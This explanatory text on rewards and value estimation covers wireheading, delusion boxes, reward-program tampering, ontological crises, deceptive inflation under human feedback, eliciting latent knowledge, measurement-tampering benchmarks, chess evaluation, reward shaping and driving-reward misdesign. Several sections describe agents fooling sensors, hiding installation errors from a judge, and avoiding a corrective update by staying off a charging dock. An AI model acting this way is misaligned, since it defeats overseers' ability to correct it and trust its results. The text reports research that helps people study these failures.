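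The two ways of scoring give different results when the table robot considers taping a picture of a clear table over its lens. Its model predicts that the camera will show a clear table while eight items are still standing on the real one. The plan scores 0, the maximum, if the robot scores the predicted image, and −8 if it scores the items in its model. The calculation has to include the robot's own actions, because the robot knows to distrust the picture from its memory of taping over the lens.

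Hibbard uses a small example to show that such an agent has a reason to keep its sensors clear. Three hidden switches in the environment usually follow a repeating cycle of seven patterns, but at each step there is a 1% chance that one of them goes the wrong way. The agent can see two of the switches and can overwrite both readings. It earns 1 whenever its own setting matches the third switch. If the third switch is equally likely to be on or off, the agent averages 0.5 whatever it does. To earn more, it has to predict the third switch as reliably as it can, and for that it needs true readings of the other two. Hibbard proves that the agent will not overwrite them.

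The proof depends on the 1%, because in a world without chance an agent that has learned the rules can predict everything without looking. Hibbard notes that its utility function then places no extra value on observing. He also says that he argues from examples and has no proof for a broad class of agents. A model-based score is also only as good as the model. *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* observes that an agent with a bad model has simpler problems than wireheading. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot himself while trying to dry his hair. *Wireheading* is the usual name for this kind of self-stimulation, and it comes from experiments in which rats neglected food to press a lever wired to their brains' pleasure centres.

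An agent that is still learning what to value can cheat in another way. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) distinguishes deluding oneself to satisfy a fixed utility function from shifting the evidence toward a utility function that is easier to satisfy. Having the agent score its model of the world removes the incentive for self-delusion. But a robot that learns its standards from the user's complaints could still gain by working only when the user is out, because it would hear fewer complaints and learn that the user doesn't mind much.

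### Tampering with the scorer

The reward function is a program on a computer, and an agent that can reach that computer can change both the program and its inputs. Everitt and colleagues treat these as separate problems. The delusion box is a case of tampering with the function's inputs. Their example of tampering with the function itself is a small grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the initial program mistakenly gives +1 for rocks and −1 for diamonds. If the agent passes the user's square, the user corrects the program. Two other squares let the agent flip the signs itself.

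What the agent does depends on which version of the program it uses to judge its plans. A standard agent scores each future state with whatever program will be installed by then. The alternative, which Everitt and colleagues trace to Jürgen Schmidhuber's work on self-rewriting programs, is to score every future state with the program installed now:

standard: R(s₁; program at step 1) + R(s₂; program at step 2) + …

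current: R(s₁; program now) + R(s₂; program now) + …

Under the second formula, a future program that gives everything the top score has no value to the agent, because the agent doesn't use that program to judge the plan. But changing the program also changes the agent's later choices, which a planner may or may not take into account.

| How the agent scores future states | What it assumes about its later choices | What it does in the grid |
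|---|---|---|
| With the program installed by then | They follow that program | Sets rocks and diamonds both to +1 and collects both |
| With the present program | They follow whatever program is installed by then | Avoids the user and the sign-flipping squares, and collects rocks |
| With the present program | They still follow the present program | Doesn't avoid the user, gets corrected, and collects diamonds |

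Suppose the table robot's manufacturer plans to send an update tonight that stops counting glasses with drinks in them against the score. A robot that judges plans by its present score and foresees the update's effect has a reason to stay off the charging dock where it would receive the update, because afterward it would leave those glasses on the table. A robot that plans as if it will always follow its present score has no such reason, so it docks when its battery is low. But it also does nothing to stop a burglar or a software fault from changing its score. Everitt and colleagues leave the choice to the designer, who has to decide whether protecting the program from accidents matters more than letting the user change it.

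Both results rest on assumptions that can fail in practice. One is that the program affects the world only through the agent's actions. If other machines can read the robot's score, the robot might win their cooperation by installing a friendlier one.

Everitt and colleagues also show how to combine these methods with a score on beliefs. One practical difficulty is that the reward function has to interpret the belief state, which is a list of numbers. One predictive model might represent a 90% belief in "half full" as (0.9, 0.1), and a retrained one might represent it as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that reads the first number would then encourage the opposite behaviour, although the situation was the same. An agent that foresees this may try to prevent the retraining. Even if the model doesn't change, belief-based scoring prevents input tampering only if the reward function can determine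 from the belief state whether the task is done. An agent with no incentive to tamper can also still pursue a badly written score, like the robot that broke a plate while carrying two hasty armfuls but never altered its software.

### When the model has no entry for what matters

A utility function defined on an agent's model of the world must refer to something in that model. Hibbard suggests writing the function in terms of a description, such as "1 when John Smith is healthy, and 0 otherwise", and matching the description to whatever structure the agent learns. If nothing matches, the agent fails or keeps looking for a match.

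de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considered agents that replace their model after someone has already defined a utility function on it. An ontology here is the set of states and objects that a model contains. An agent whose physics consists of moving atoms might have the goal of keeping a room at a certain temperature. When it adopts quantum physics, its new model may not mention atoms at all, and the goal no longer says which states are better. de Blanc calls this an ontological crisis.

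He proposes translating the new model into the old one. For each new state, a map φ (phi) gives a probability for each old state it might correspond to. The new state's utility is the average of the old states' utilities, weighted by those probabilities. To find φ, he looks for a pair of maps, one in each direction, that let each model stand in for the other. If an agent translates a state from the new model into the old one, predicts the result of an action there, and translates that result back, it should get nearly what the new model predicts directly. The two models should also agree on what the agent will see. A program adjusts both maps to make the total disagreement as small as it can. It measures disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another.

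de Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four places and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. The best of ten runs matched the ends to the ends, the second place to the second, the fourth to the old third, and divided the middle place almost equally between the old second and third. The right-hand end kept its utility of 1 and everywhere else got 0, as most people would expect.

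In this test, the goal was at an end, which the agent can identify with its sensors. If the agent had wanted to stand in the third of the four places, the same map would give the fourth place in the new model a utility of 1 and the middle place 0.496. That is a reasonable compromise, but the people who set the goal didn't choose it. The method also fits the maps to what the models predict, so it doesn't account for which differences the user cares about. It is most likely to merge states that behave almost alike, such as a guest's abandoned drink and one she means to finish. De Blanc himself calls the method ad hoc and says it applies only to one class of models and takes too much computation for large ones.

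Wentworth's *The Pointers Problem* (2020) argues that the difficulty exists before any model changes, because people's values already refer to things in their own models of the world. Those things are mostly latent variables, which people infer but never observe directly. The host wants the guest to feel welcome, but can observe only a smile that might be polite. Some of the things people value may not even exist. Wentworth's example is someone who wants ghosts to be happy, not just to believe that they are, and it is hard to say what a machine should do about that.

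A machine that uses the person's model inherits the person's mistakes and predicts badly, but the things the person values may not be defined in the machine's own model. Wentworth thinks some of them will be, since a concept such as "tree" picks out a pattern that would be useful in any good model of the Earth. There is still no general way to say which of the person's concepts have a counterpart in the machine's model and what that counterpart is.

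A commenter on the post doubts that designers should look for a general translation at all. People already revise their values when something they cared about turns out not to exist, and the machine could learn how they would endorse doing it. The commenter also questions whether the machine's beliefs should replace the person's. If a machine believes that the moon is made of blue cheese, a person has good reason to distrust its plans even if its utility function is perfect. If the person does trust the machine's model, a machine that reasons from the person's beliefs will trust that model too. Much of the problem then becomes working out which beliefs people would endorse on reflection.

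### Judges who see a photograph

Designers often ask people to judge the results instead of writing a score. Like the robot, these people see only part of the state. Wentworth describes a machine that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. The person ranks a world low if the pictures include news of mass graves, but misses killings that no picture shows. The machine may conclude that the person wants atrocities kept out of the news.

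*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses this problem for systems that learn a reward from human comparisons. In its model, the judge sees an observation, forms a belief about what happened, and prefers the option with the higher expected return under that belief. Standard training assumes the judge saw everything. When each state always produces the same observation, the system therefore learns to score each trajectory by how good it looks to the judge rather than by how good it is.

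Suppose the user judges the robot by one photograph of the table. A careful robot leaves a tottering stack where it is, and the user gives the result 0.8. A hasty robot clears everything except the guest's glass, but it breaks a plate half the time and puts the pieces in the bin. Its true average is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5. But the table always looks perfect in the photograph, and if the user thinks that one perfect photograph in ten hides a breakage, the user gives the hasty robot 0.9. Training on these judgements produces the hasty robot. Lang and colleagues call this deceptive inflation, which occurs when the judge overestimates a policy's results more on average than those of a reference policy, and the policy also looks better to the judge than the reference policy does. The definition does not require an intention to deceive.

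A suspicious judge creates the opposite problem. Say a robot never breaks anything, but the user thinks half of all perfect photographs hide a breakage and so scores the robot's work 0.5. The robot can raise its score by lining up every plate on the counter for the photograph. The user can now see that the plates are whole but has to put them away, and scores the work 0.85. The robot has raised the judged score by lowering the true score from 1 to 0.85. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification, and compare it to a doctoral student who spends the whole weekly meeting proving that last week's work got done, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

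They prove, again assuming that each state always produces the same observation, that if training on the judge's feedback favours a policy that isn't truly optimal, that policy shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both when compared with any truly optimal policy the feedback doesn't favour. The result applies to an ideal learner with unlimited comparisons, so collecting more feedback of the same kind doesn't help.

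Training an agent sometimes works better when it accounts for what the judge can see. Lang and colleagues simulated an agent that installs software while a judge reads only the log. The agent can suppress error messages, which makes a failed installation look like one it never attempted, or print long logs that the judge would rather not read. In four settings, standard training never found the best policy. Training that used the judge's actual beliefs found it in three, though Lang and colleagues attributed one of those successes to luck. In the fourth, the agent kept hiding errors. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors, so no one can tell from the judge's choices how much the judge minds the suppression. The judges were simulated, and the experimenters knew their beliefs exactly. They would have to estimate the beliefs of real people,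 which vary from person to person.

### Asking the model what it knows

If the judge can't see the broken plate, people may still be able to get that information from the robot's model. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) sets out this idea using the example of a vault with a diamond in it and a machine that operates the vault's defences. A predictor takes video from a camera in the vault and a possible plan, and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge the predicted videos, and the machine carries out the plan whose video looks best. Some plans let a thief take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera, and their videos look just as good as those of plans that keep the diamond safe.

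More cameras would help, and the report recommends them. But a plan sophisticated enough to fool one camera might fool several, and Christiano and colleagues don't want the owner to have to keep buying sensors to protect the diamond from the owner's own security system. They note that the predictor must have represented the tampering somehow to predict what the camera would show. So they would add a second output, a reporter, that uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

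The reporter has to be trained on answers from people, who can answer reliably only for scenes they understand. At least two kinds of reporter would give correct answers for all of those scenes. The direct translator converts the predictor's account of the world into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's location and checks whether it is inside the vault. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from watching the video. The two agree whenever the person would be right, so the training data can't distinguish them, but they disagree in the cases of tampering that the reporter is meant to reveal. If the people who label the scenes make mistakes, the simulator fits the data better than the direct translator because it reproduces those mistakes.

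De Blanc raised the problem of carrying meaning from an old model to a new one. Here the human's model takes the place of the old one, and Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report* describes this problem as the core difficulty. The organisation later held a contest for solutions. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes one strategy that uses pairs of worlds that look identical on camera, one with the diamond safe and one with it stolen. A human simulator has to give the same answers in both, so training could reward reporters whose answers differ. But a reporter can be sensitive to the hidden difference without describing it truthfully.

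*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turns the vault into tests for language models. It introduces four sets of text examples, and each example has several measurements meant to show whether some outcome occurred. In one set, the examples are short Python programs in which a "protector" and a "robber" act on a list that starts with a diamond in it. Three measurements check the greatest shine of any item in the list, the greatest hardness of any item, and whether the list's printed description mentions a diamond. In one example, all three checks pass even though the robber has removed the diamond. The robber leaves an equally hard rock in its place, and the protector's code has replaced the shine and description checks with versions that always pass.

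The training data includes 5,000 trusted programs, which use only simple actions that never fool all three measurements, so the measurements can be believed. It also includes 20,000 untrusted programs. All three measurements indicate a diamond in half of these, and they are wrong in one in five of those cases. A detector has to tell the real successes from the fake ones without seeing a correct label for any untrusted example. The detector is graded on the probability that it gives a randomly chosen real success a higher score than a randomly chosen fake one, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1.

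In 2023, Roger and colleagues' techniques beat simple baselines on most of the four datasets but did not reach maximum performance. The researchers wrote the tampering into the examples by hand rather than training a model to tamper, so the benchmark measures how well a detector recognises tricks that people thought of. The benchmark also supplies a set of examples known to be free of tampering. Roger and colleagues suggest that a developer could get such a set by training a system to imitate people, then collecting examples while its actions are still easy to follow, before training it further for reward.

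## Estimating what a situation will lead to

A robot that knows exactly where every dish on a table is can still misjudge the situation if it ignores what might happen next. Most of a situation's worth usually comes from what follows it. If a robot receives a reward of 1 at every step and the discount factor γ is 0.9, its return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, and the next step contributes 10% of it. With γ = 0.99, the return is 100 and the next step contributes 1%. An agent therefore needs good estimates of value.

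### Values from other values

Nobody can list every future, but the Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, makes this unnecessary. It defines the value of a state as the average of the next reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

V(s) = E[r + γV(s′)]

Here s is the present state, r the next reward and s′ the next state. E is the average over what the agent might do and how the world might respond. If the agent always acts as well as possible, it takes the action a with the highest average:

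V*(s) = maxₐ E[r + γV*(s′)]

In the earlier example of Sam's weekends, relaxing while sick brings no reward and a 50% chance of recovery. Being healthy is worth 35.71, being sick is worth 23.81, and γ is 0.8. The equation gives 0 + 0.8 × (0.5 × 35.71 + 0.5 × 23.81) = 23.81, which matches the value of being sick. That value appears on both sides, so the equation is a test of whether a set of values is consistent. With few enough states, a computer can start from any guesses and repeatedly replace each one with the value the right-hand side gives. Each round multiplies the largest error by at most γ.

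That calculation requires the probability of each next state, which a household robot rarely knows. Temporal-difference learning uses the steps the robot actually takes instead:

V(s) ← V(s) + α[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The step size α sets how far each experience moves the estimate. Suppose the robot is at the kitchen door with some plates, in a state it values at 4. It delivers one plate, receives a reward of 1, and arrives in a state it values at 5. With γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5, which is 1.5 more than the old estimate. With α = 0.1, the robot raises its estimate by a tenth of that difference, from 4 to 4.15.

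The target is partly a guess, because the 5 is also an estimate. But it includes one real reward, and the robot can learn from it without waiting for the evening to end. The drawback is that the estimates for earlier states are slow to reflect a later reward. Suppose the robot loses 10 points for a breakage, and passes through three states on the way to it: stacking the plates, carrying them and wobbling. All three estimates start at 0. The first accident lowers the value of wobbling to −1 and changes nothing else. The second lowers wobbling to −1.9 and carrying to −0.09. The value of stacking changes only on the third accident, and by less than a hundredth of a point, even though the robot could have avoided the accident at that stage by taking fewer plates.

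The robot could instead wait until the end of the evening and move every estimate towards the return that actually followed. All three would then change after the first accident, but each would also be affected by chance events from the whole evening. Many algorithms mix the two methods.

### A score for a chess position

The only reward in chess is the result of the game, so a position's value before the last move depends entirely on what follows. In *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, Shannon (1950) notes that an exact evaluation would need only three values: +1 if White can force a win, −1 if Black can, and 0 otherwise. Computing this evaluation from the opening position would mean following about 10¹²⁰ lines of play, which would take more than 10⁹⁰ years at a million lines a second.

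He offered a rough formula as an illustration:

score = 200 × kings + 9 × queens + 5 × rooks + 3 × (bishops and knights) + pawns − 0.5 × weak pawns + 0.1 × moves

Each quantity is White's count minus Black's. The weak pawns are the doubled, backward and isolated pawns added together. The moves are the legal moves each side has. The king's weight of 200 is larger than everything else combined.

Suppose White has six pawns to Black's seven, and the other pieces are equal. White has no weak pawns, while Black has one of each of the three kinds. White has 38 legal moves and Black has 27. The score is −1 + 0.5 × 3 + 0.1 × 11 = +1.6, so White is ahead despite being a pawn down.

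Shannon called the last two weights rough estimates, and the formula's scores after White's first move show how rough they are. If White opens by moving the king's pawn, White has 30 possible moves to Black's 20, and the formula gives White +1.0, the worth of a whole pawn. The score is the same whether the pawn moves one square or two, although most players think two is better.

A graded score is useful in practice because, unlike the exact score, it reflects the size of an advantage. Any winning position is as good as any other between perfect players, but when players make mistakes, being a queen ahead is an easy win and being a pawn ahead may be a very difficult one.

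The formula fails badly in the middle of an exchange. When White captures Black's queen, the score jumps by 9, even if Black is about to take White's queen in return. Shannon proposed playing out possible moves and applying the formula at the end of each sequence. The program assumes that Black will pick the reply that is worst for White, and chooses the move whose worst reply leaves the highest score. In his example, White has three moves with three replies each, and the worst results are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first move. This is the Bellman equation with no discount, no rewards along the way, and an opponent who minimises the score. The formula estimates the value of everything after the last move searched.

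Search and the formula work well together because search finds captures and threats, which change the position quickly, while the formula measures lasting features, such as weak pawns. But search takes a lot of computation. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, looking three moves ahead for each side produces about a billion positions. Shannon therefore suggested following forceful moves further than others and applying the formula only to quiet positions, where no capture is about to change the score.

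### Past the last move searched

A program has to stop searching somewhere, and *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program* (Berliner, 1973) calls the resulting errors the horizon effect. Berliner's best-known example comes from his thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (1974), and *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) replays it in modern notation.

A chess program is playing White, and Black's pawns are about to trap its bishop. The program searches three half-moves ahead (a half-move is one move by one side) and then checks only for captures. If the bishop retreats at once, the search finds the pawn advance that traps it. The program then tries pushing a pawn in the centre first. Black takes that pawn and the bishop retreats, which uses up the three half-moves. The pawn advance that traps the bishop now falls beyond the search, and the check for captures misses it because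 it isn't a capture. The program therefore scores the pawn push as losing a pawn but saving the bishop.

The threat remains on the next turn, and the program gives up a rook for a bishop to postpone it again. By Shannon's weights, these two diversions lose 1 + 2 = 3 points, as much as the bishop is worth, and Black can still trap the bishop. Berliner had watched programs turn good positions into hopeless ones by doing this five or six moves in a row.

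A household robot could make the same mistake. Suppose it plans three seconds ahead and a stack of plates is sliding towards the edge of the counter. Pushing a glass under the stack might delay the fall by four seconds. The robot would then judge the push safe because the plates fall after its plan ends, and it would lose the glass as well as the plates.

The horizon can also make a program take a gain too early. In another of Berliner's positions, White has a pawn close to becoming a queen. The program advances it immediately, and Black has to give up a knight to stop it. White could have made two quiet bishop moves first and then gotten a queen without giving Black that option, but the queen would have appeared beyond the horizon.

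However far a program looks ahead, a longer threat can in principle lie beyond its horizon, so Berliner thought that looking further ahead could never deal with the problem adequately. Searching deeper has nevertheless helped more than he expected. Friedel gives a 1983 test position in which programs of the time threw away a win, and reports that in 2020 an engine running in a web page found the win with a thousandth of a second per move.

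Modern chess programs search deeply by skipping most moves. According to the documentation for Stockfish, a leading open-source program, version 15.1 considered only about 1.5 moves per half-move at a depth of 50. As a result, it sometimes misses a short checkmate that an exhaustive search would find at a lower depth.

### Evaluations learned from games

Shannon suggested that a program might adjust the weights in its formula according to the results of its games, but he knew of no practical way to do this. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaZero replaced the formula with a neural network trained on games the program played against itself. The network takes a position and outputs a list of promising moves and a single number for the position's value.

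LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020), from an open-source project modelled on AlphaZero, explains that AlphaZero's output is the expected game score, with a draw counted as half a win. A position scored 0.5 can be a certain draw or an even chance of winning and losing. A player who needs a win in the last round of a tournament would want the second kind of position, but both get the same score. Since July 2019, LCZero's networks have predicted the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss separately.

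Stockfish still displays its scores in pawns, although a small neural network now evaluates positions and the unit has little to do with material. A score of 1.0 means a 50% chance of winning. A score of 0.0 means that a win and a loss are equally likely and a draw is almost certain. These probabilities come from games between Stockfish and an equally strong copy of itself, with 60 seconds per side and 0.6 seconds added per move. Against a weak opponent, even a position with a negative score may lead to a win. The value of a situation always depends on who acts next and how well, so carrying four plates at once is worth more to a robot with a steady arm than to one with an unsteady arm.

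The developers refit the scale as the program changes. NCM's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026), a record of one development version, includes a refit based on about two million games. A position that used to show 0.78 now shows roughly 1.00, but the program picks the same moves because the change affects only the displayed numbers. A utility scale can also be rescaled without changing which actions are chosen.

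### Planning inside a learned model

A chess program can search because it has the rules of the game. Nobody can write rules nearly as exact for a dining room, so a robot has to learn a world model, a network that predicts what follows from its actions. It can then search using the model's predictions.

DeepMind's MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero, learned to play chess, Go, shogi and Atari video games this way without being given their rules. One network turns what the agent observes into a list of numbers called a hidden state. Another takes a hidden state and an action, and predicts the next hidden state and the reward. A third estimates the value of a hidden state and suggests actions. Training compares the predicted rewards and values with what happened in play, and the suggested actions with the results of the search. It does not require the hidden state to reproduce the board or the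 screen.

The model can leave out so much because the Bellman equation uses only rewards and values. If two situations lead to the same rewards after every possible sequence of actions, a planner can treat them as one without loss. The designer's score for the table doesn't depend on the colour of the tablecloth, whether a plate is broken or whether the guest is coming back, so the model can ignore all three. If the designer later adds a penalty for breakage, the model may not represent breakage at all, and the robot will then have to learn about it from new experience.

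Dreamer is another family of agents, which Murphy lists among the world models trained to predict observations. It learns to reconstruct camera images as well as to predict rewards, then improves its behaviour on imagined trajectories inside the model. Each trajectory ends with an estimate of the value of everything that would follow, which serves the same purpose as Shannon's formula at the end of a search. A broken plate changes the image, so training encourages Dreamer to represent it even if it doesn't affect the reward. Training also encourages the model to represent irrelevant details such as wallpaper. A little liquid in the bottom of a glass covers very few pixels, so leaving it out barely increases the reconstruction error.

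### Scoring the steps of a long answer

A language model may write hundreds of lines before it finishes a hard problem. If training checks only the final answer, all of those lines share a single reward. An outcome reward model scores the finished answer, while a process reward model is a network that scores each step.

A step's score can measure whether the step is correct or how likely the work so far is to lead to a right answer. This likelihood is a value in the sense of the Bellman equation, and developers can estimate it by having the language model finish the same partial solution many times. Suppose 12 of 16 attempts succeed when they start after line 3, but only 4 of 16 when they start after line 4. Line 4 cut the estimated chance of success from 75% to 25%, so it probably contains a mistake.

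Smaller changes are harder to detect. If the true chance is 50%, an estimate from 16 attempts has a standard error of 12.5 percentage points, and reducing that to 2.5 takes 400 attempts for each line. The line with the highest estimate also tends to be one whose estimate is too high.

The correctness of unfinished work can differ from its chance of success. A mistake that the model will notice two lines later may barely affect that chance, and a correct line that only restates the question doesn't improve it. People who grade unfinished work may be judging either one, and a system that treats their estimate of the work's chance of success as a reward will learn the wrong objective.

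The way each line is scored also affects what training encourages. Suppose a model gets 0.1 for each correct line and 1 for a right final answer. Ten useful lines and a right answer then score 2, while thirty truisms and a wrong answer score 3. If the score for each line is instead the change it makes to the chance of success, a truism adds nothing. The total is then the final chance minus the initial one, however many lines the model writes.

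### Bonuses that cancel

Designers often add bonuses for progress because an agent that receives a reward only at the end may take a very long time to find it. This practice, called reward shaping, can go wrong. In 1998 Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and gave it a bonus for progress. The agent learned to ride in a loop, collecting the bonus repeatedly.

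Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses avoid this. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and pays a bonus for each move from s to s′:

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Potentials came up earlier as a way of scoring a trajectory by its start and end alone. Here they are added to an existing reward, and the proof is short. Along a trajectory s₀, s₁, s₂, …, the discounted bonuses add up to

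[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The γΦ(s₁) added in the first bracket cancels with the one subtracted in the second, the γ²Φ(s₂) added in the second cancels with the one subtracted in the third, and so on. If the potentials are bounded and γ is below 1, only −Φ(s₀) remains. The agent can't change where it started, so the bonuses shift every policy's return by the same amount and don't change which policy is best. If the task can end, the designer should set the potential of every final state to 0 so that the final state's term also disappears.

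Suppose a robot has to take a plate from the table to the sink and then put it away in the cupboard, which ends the task and earns a reward of 3. With γ = 0.9, doing this in two steps is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. If the designer adds a bonus of 1 whenever the plate goes from the table to the sink, finishing the job is worth 1 + 2.7 = 3.7. But the robot can also carry the plate back to the table and collect the bonus again every second step, which is worth 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … = 5.26, so it will carry the plate back and forth forever.

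Suppose the sink has a potential of 1, and the table and cupboard have potentials of 0. Taking the plate to the sink earns a bonus of 0.9 × 1 − 0 = 0.9, and taking it back earns 0.9 × 0 − 1 = −1. The return trip comes one step later, so its bonus is discounted by a factor of 0.9, and the full loop is worth 0.9 + 0.9 × (−1) = 0. Putting the plate away earns the reward of 3 plus a bonus of −1, for a total of 2. Finishing the job is therefore worth 0.9 + 0.9 × 2 = 2.7, the same as without any bonus.

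Ng and colleagues also proved that any other type of bonus can make the agent choose a worse policy in some environment. A designer who knows nothing about how the environment behaves can't rule this out, though another bonus may be harmless in a particular kitchen. The course notes *Reward Shaping* credit Evan Porteus with an earlier version of the positive result in 1975, and Devlin and Kudenko with extending it in 2012 to potentials that change over time.

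Wiewiora shows in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that a learner that receives the bonuses makes the same updates as one that receives no bonuses but starts with the potentials added to its value estimates. A potential is therefore a first guess at value rather than a change to the goal, and the best possible guess is V*. With that potential, the Bellman equation implies that the reward plus bonus averages 0 for the best action and less than 0 for every worse one, so the agent needs to look only one step ahead.

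### Plans and their goals

The philosopher John Pollock argues in *Evaluative Cognition* that a plan can't be scored by adding up the worth of the goals it achieves, because a goal's worth depends on the plan around it. For example, someone who wants vanilla ice cream might be offered some by a friend on the condition that they eat a dill pickle first, but the ice cream would be much less enjoyable after the pickle. Plans also affect each other. If running an errand would leave only enough time for a rushed visit to a friend, it may be best to run the errand and drop the visit. Pollock therefore evaluates changes to an agent's whole set of plans.

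Pollock describes a reply open to planners who use Markov decision processes, which is to do without goals and score complete states of the world. If the state records that the agent has just eaten a pickle, eating ice cream next gets a lower value. Pollock answers that there are too many states. Even 300 yes-or-no facts produce 2³⁰⁰ of them, or about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the estimated 10⁷⁸ elementary particles in the universe. He argues that agents need goals to narrow the search, because a plan built to achieve something valuable, unlike a random sequence of actions, has a reasonable chance of being worth adopting.

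A planner can evaluate states without storing a separate entry for each one. Chess has roughly 10⁴³ positions by Shannon's estimate, and his formula scores all of them with seven weights. Pollock's proposal for storing values is similar. The agent stores a number for each simple feature that matters, adds the numbers by default, and stores a combination separately only when the sum would be wrong. If ice cream is worth 5 and a pickle −1, the default for both is 4, but a separate entry of −2 for ice cream straight after a pickle can override it. Pollock calculates that 150 such features would need around 300 entries, compared with 2³⁰⁰ for a full preference ranking. The saving depends on cardinal values, because positions in a ranking can't be added.

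The agent still has to find out which combinations need their own entries. According to Pollock, people learn this from how much they like the situations they end up in. He treats this liking as a rate and adds it up over the rest of the agent's life, much as a return adds up rewards. A value network can also learn such exceptions from outcomes, but only if its training includes examples of them.

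## Writing the objective by hand, and what gets left out

Every method of estimating value needs a reward to work from, and often a designer writes that reward by hand. The designer picks measurable features of a situation, gives each one a weight, and adds up the results. Features of bad outcomes get negative weights, or penalties. Shannon's chess formula has this form, and so could a more careful score for the table:

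score = 0.4 + 0.6 × (share of the seven dishes cleared) − 0.1 × (glass taken) − 0.9 × (plates broken)

The formula gives 1 for B, 0.9 for A, 0.4 for C and 0 for D, which matches the user's answers about gambles. But it has four adjustable numbers and only four endings to fit, so the match is weak evidence that the formula is right.

The objective also scores evenings that nobody asked the user about. Clearing one dish adds 0.6 ÷ 7 = 0.086 to the score, so carrying a dish raises the expected score if the chance of breaking it is below 0.086 ÷ 0.9, or 9.5%. A robot that breaks 9% of the dishes it carries would therefore clear the whole table and break something on almost half of all evenings. Spilling wine on the rug doesn't change the score, and taking the glass lowers it by 0.1 even if the guest has gone home.

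### Features and weights

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) lists eight things that matter in a drive, including progress, collisions, fuel, the passengers' experience and effects on people outside the car. Even progress, which looks like the easiest to measure, can be scored in a way that misses differences that matter to passengers. If each trip is scored by the share of the route covered, so that a completed trip scores 1, a car that always stops halfway averages the same as a car that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before setting off, though Knox and colleagues would much rather commute in the second car.

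The weights are harder to choose because the features come in different units. One remedy is to convert everything to money. The US Department of Transportation does this for small changes in the risk of death, and in 2020 it valued one statistical life at $11.6 million. Many people dislike putting a price on life, but artint.info gives the example of officials deciding how much to spend on protecting schools from earthquakes, where those who avoid an explicit trade-off tend to undervalue the children's lives.

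The textbook also recommends sensitivity analysis, which means changing a weight to see whether the decision changes. Doubling the penalty for a broken plate halves the acceptable risk of breaking each dish, to 4.8%. If the robot breaks only one dish in a hundred, it should clear the table under either weight, so nobody needs to settle which weight is right.

### Eight checks on driving rewards

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on training self-driving cars by reinforcement learning. They studied ten of these in detail, often writing to the researchers for missing information. They also devised eight checks that a designer can run on a reward function before training, or while watching the results. Failing any of the first four means the reward function has a fault, while failing any of the others is only a warning.

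| Check | What they found, or an example |
|---|---|
| Does it reward a way of driving instead of a result? | At least 13 of 19 did |
| Does it rank drives as people would? | 7 of 9 scored a crash above staying parked |
| Does it accept only as much risk as people would? | None of 9 did |
| Has the trained agent found a loophole? | One racing car always kept to the middle of the track |
| Does it omit an outcome that matters? | Passengers' comfort, for example |
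| Does it count an outcome twice? | Penalties for collisions and for repairs overlap |
| Did the designers tune it by trial and error? | All 8 groups that described their process did |
| Is the published description incomplete? | 9 of 10 were |

The first check is for shaping bonuses, which can change which policy is best unless they are potential-based. One of the rewards penalised changing lanes. Staying in lane usually goes with smooth driving, but the penalty also discourages moving over to give an unpredictable pedestrian more room.

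For the second check, Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. The reward from the 2017 paper that introduced CARLA, a driving simulator, gives 1 point per metre of progress and, by their account, subtracts 0.00002 points for a total wreck, equivalent to losing 0.02 millimetres of progress. On a one-kilometre route, the crashed car scores about 501 and the parked car 0.

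Two of the nine rewards rank the crash below staying parked, so Knox and colleagues asked how much risk they accept. By the continuity axiom, driving is exactly as good as staying put at some probability p of success:

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

One reward was for crossing a junction. A successful crossing scores 0.8, a crash −10.1, and waiting until time runs out −1. Solving for p gives 9.1 ÷ 10.9 = 0.835, or about five successful crossings for each crash. Each crossing is roughly 20 metres long, so under this reward a car that crashes every 0.11 km is as good as one that stays put. The other reward breaks even at 1.02 km per collision. (The paper prints a crash return of −515.71 for it, but the stated formula gives about −2,342, and 1.02 km follows from that figure.)

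For comparison, Knox and colleagues estimated how far drunk American 16- and 17-year-olds drive per collision. Even under the stricter reward, a car that crashes about 2,000 times as often as these teenagers would be rated acceptable. The researchers had to assume many route lengths and speeds, and one of the nine rewards was for a racing game, where real-world safety doesn't apply, but the gap is large enough to allow for substantial error.

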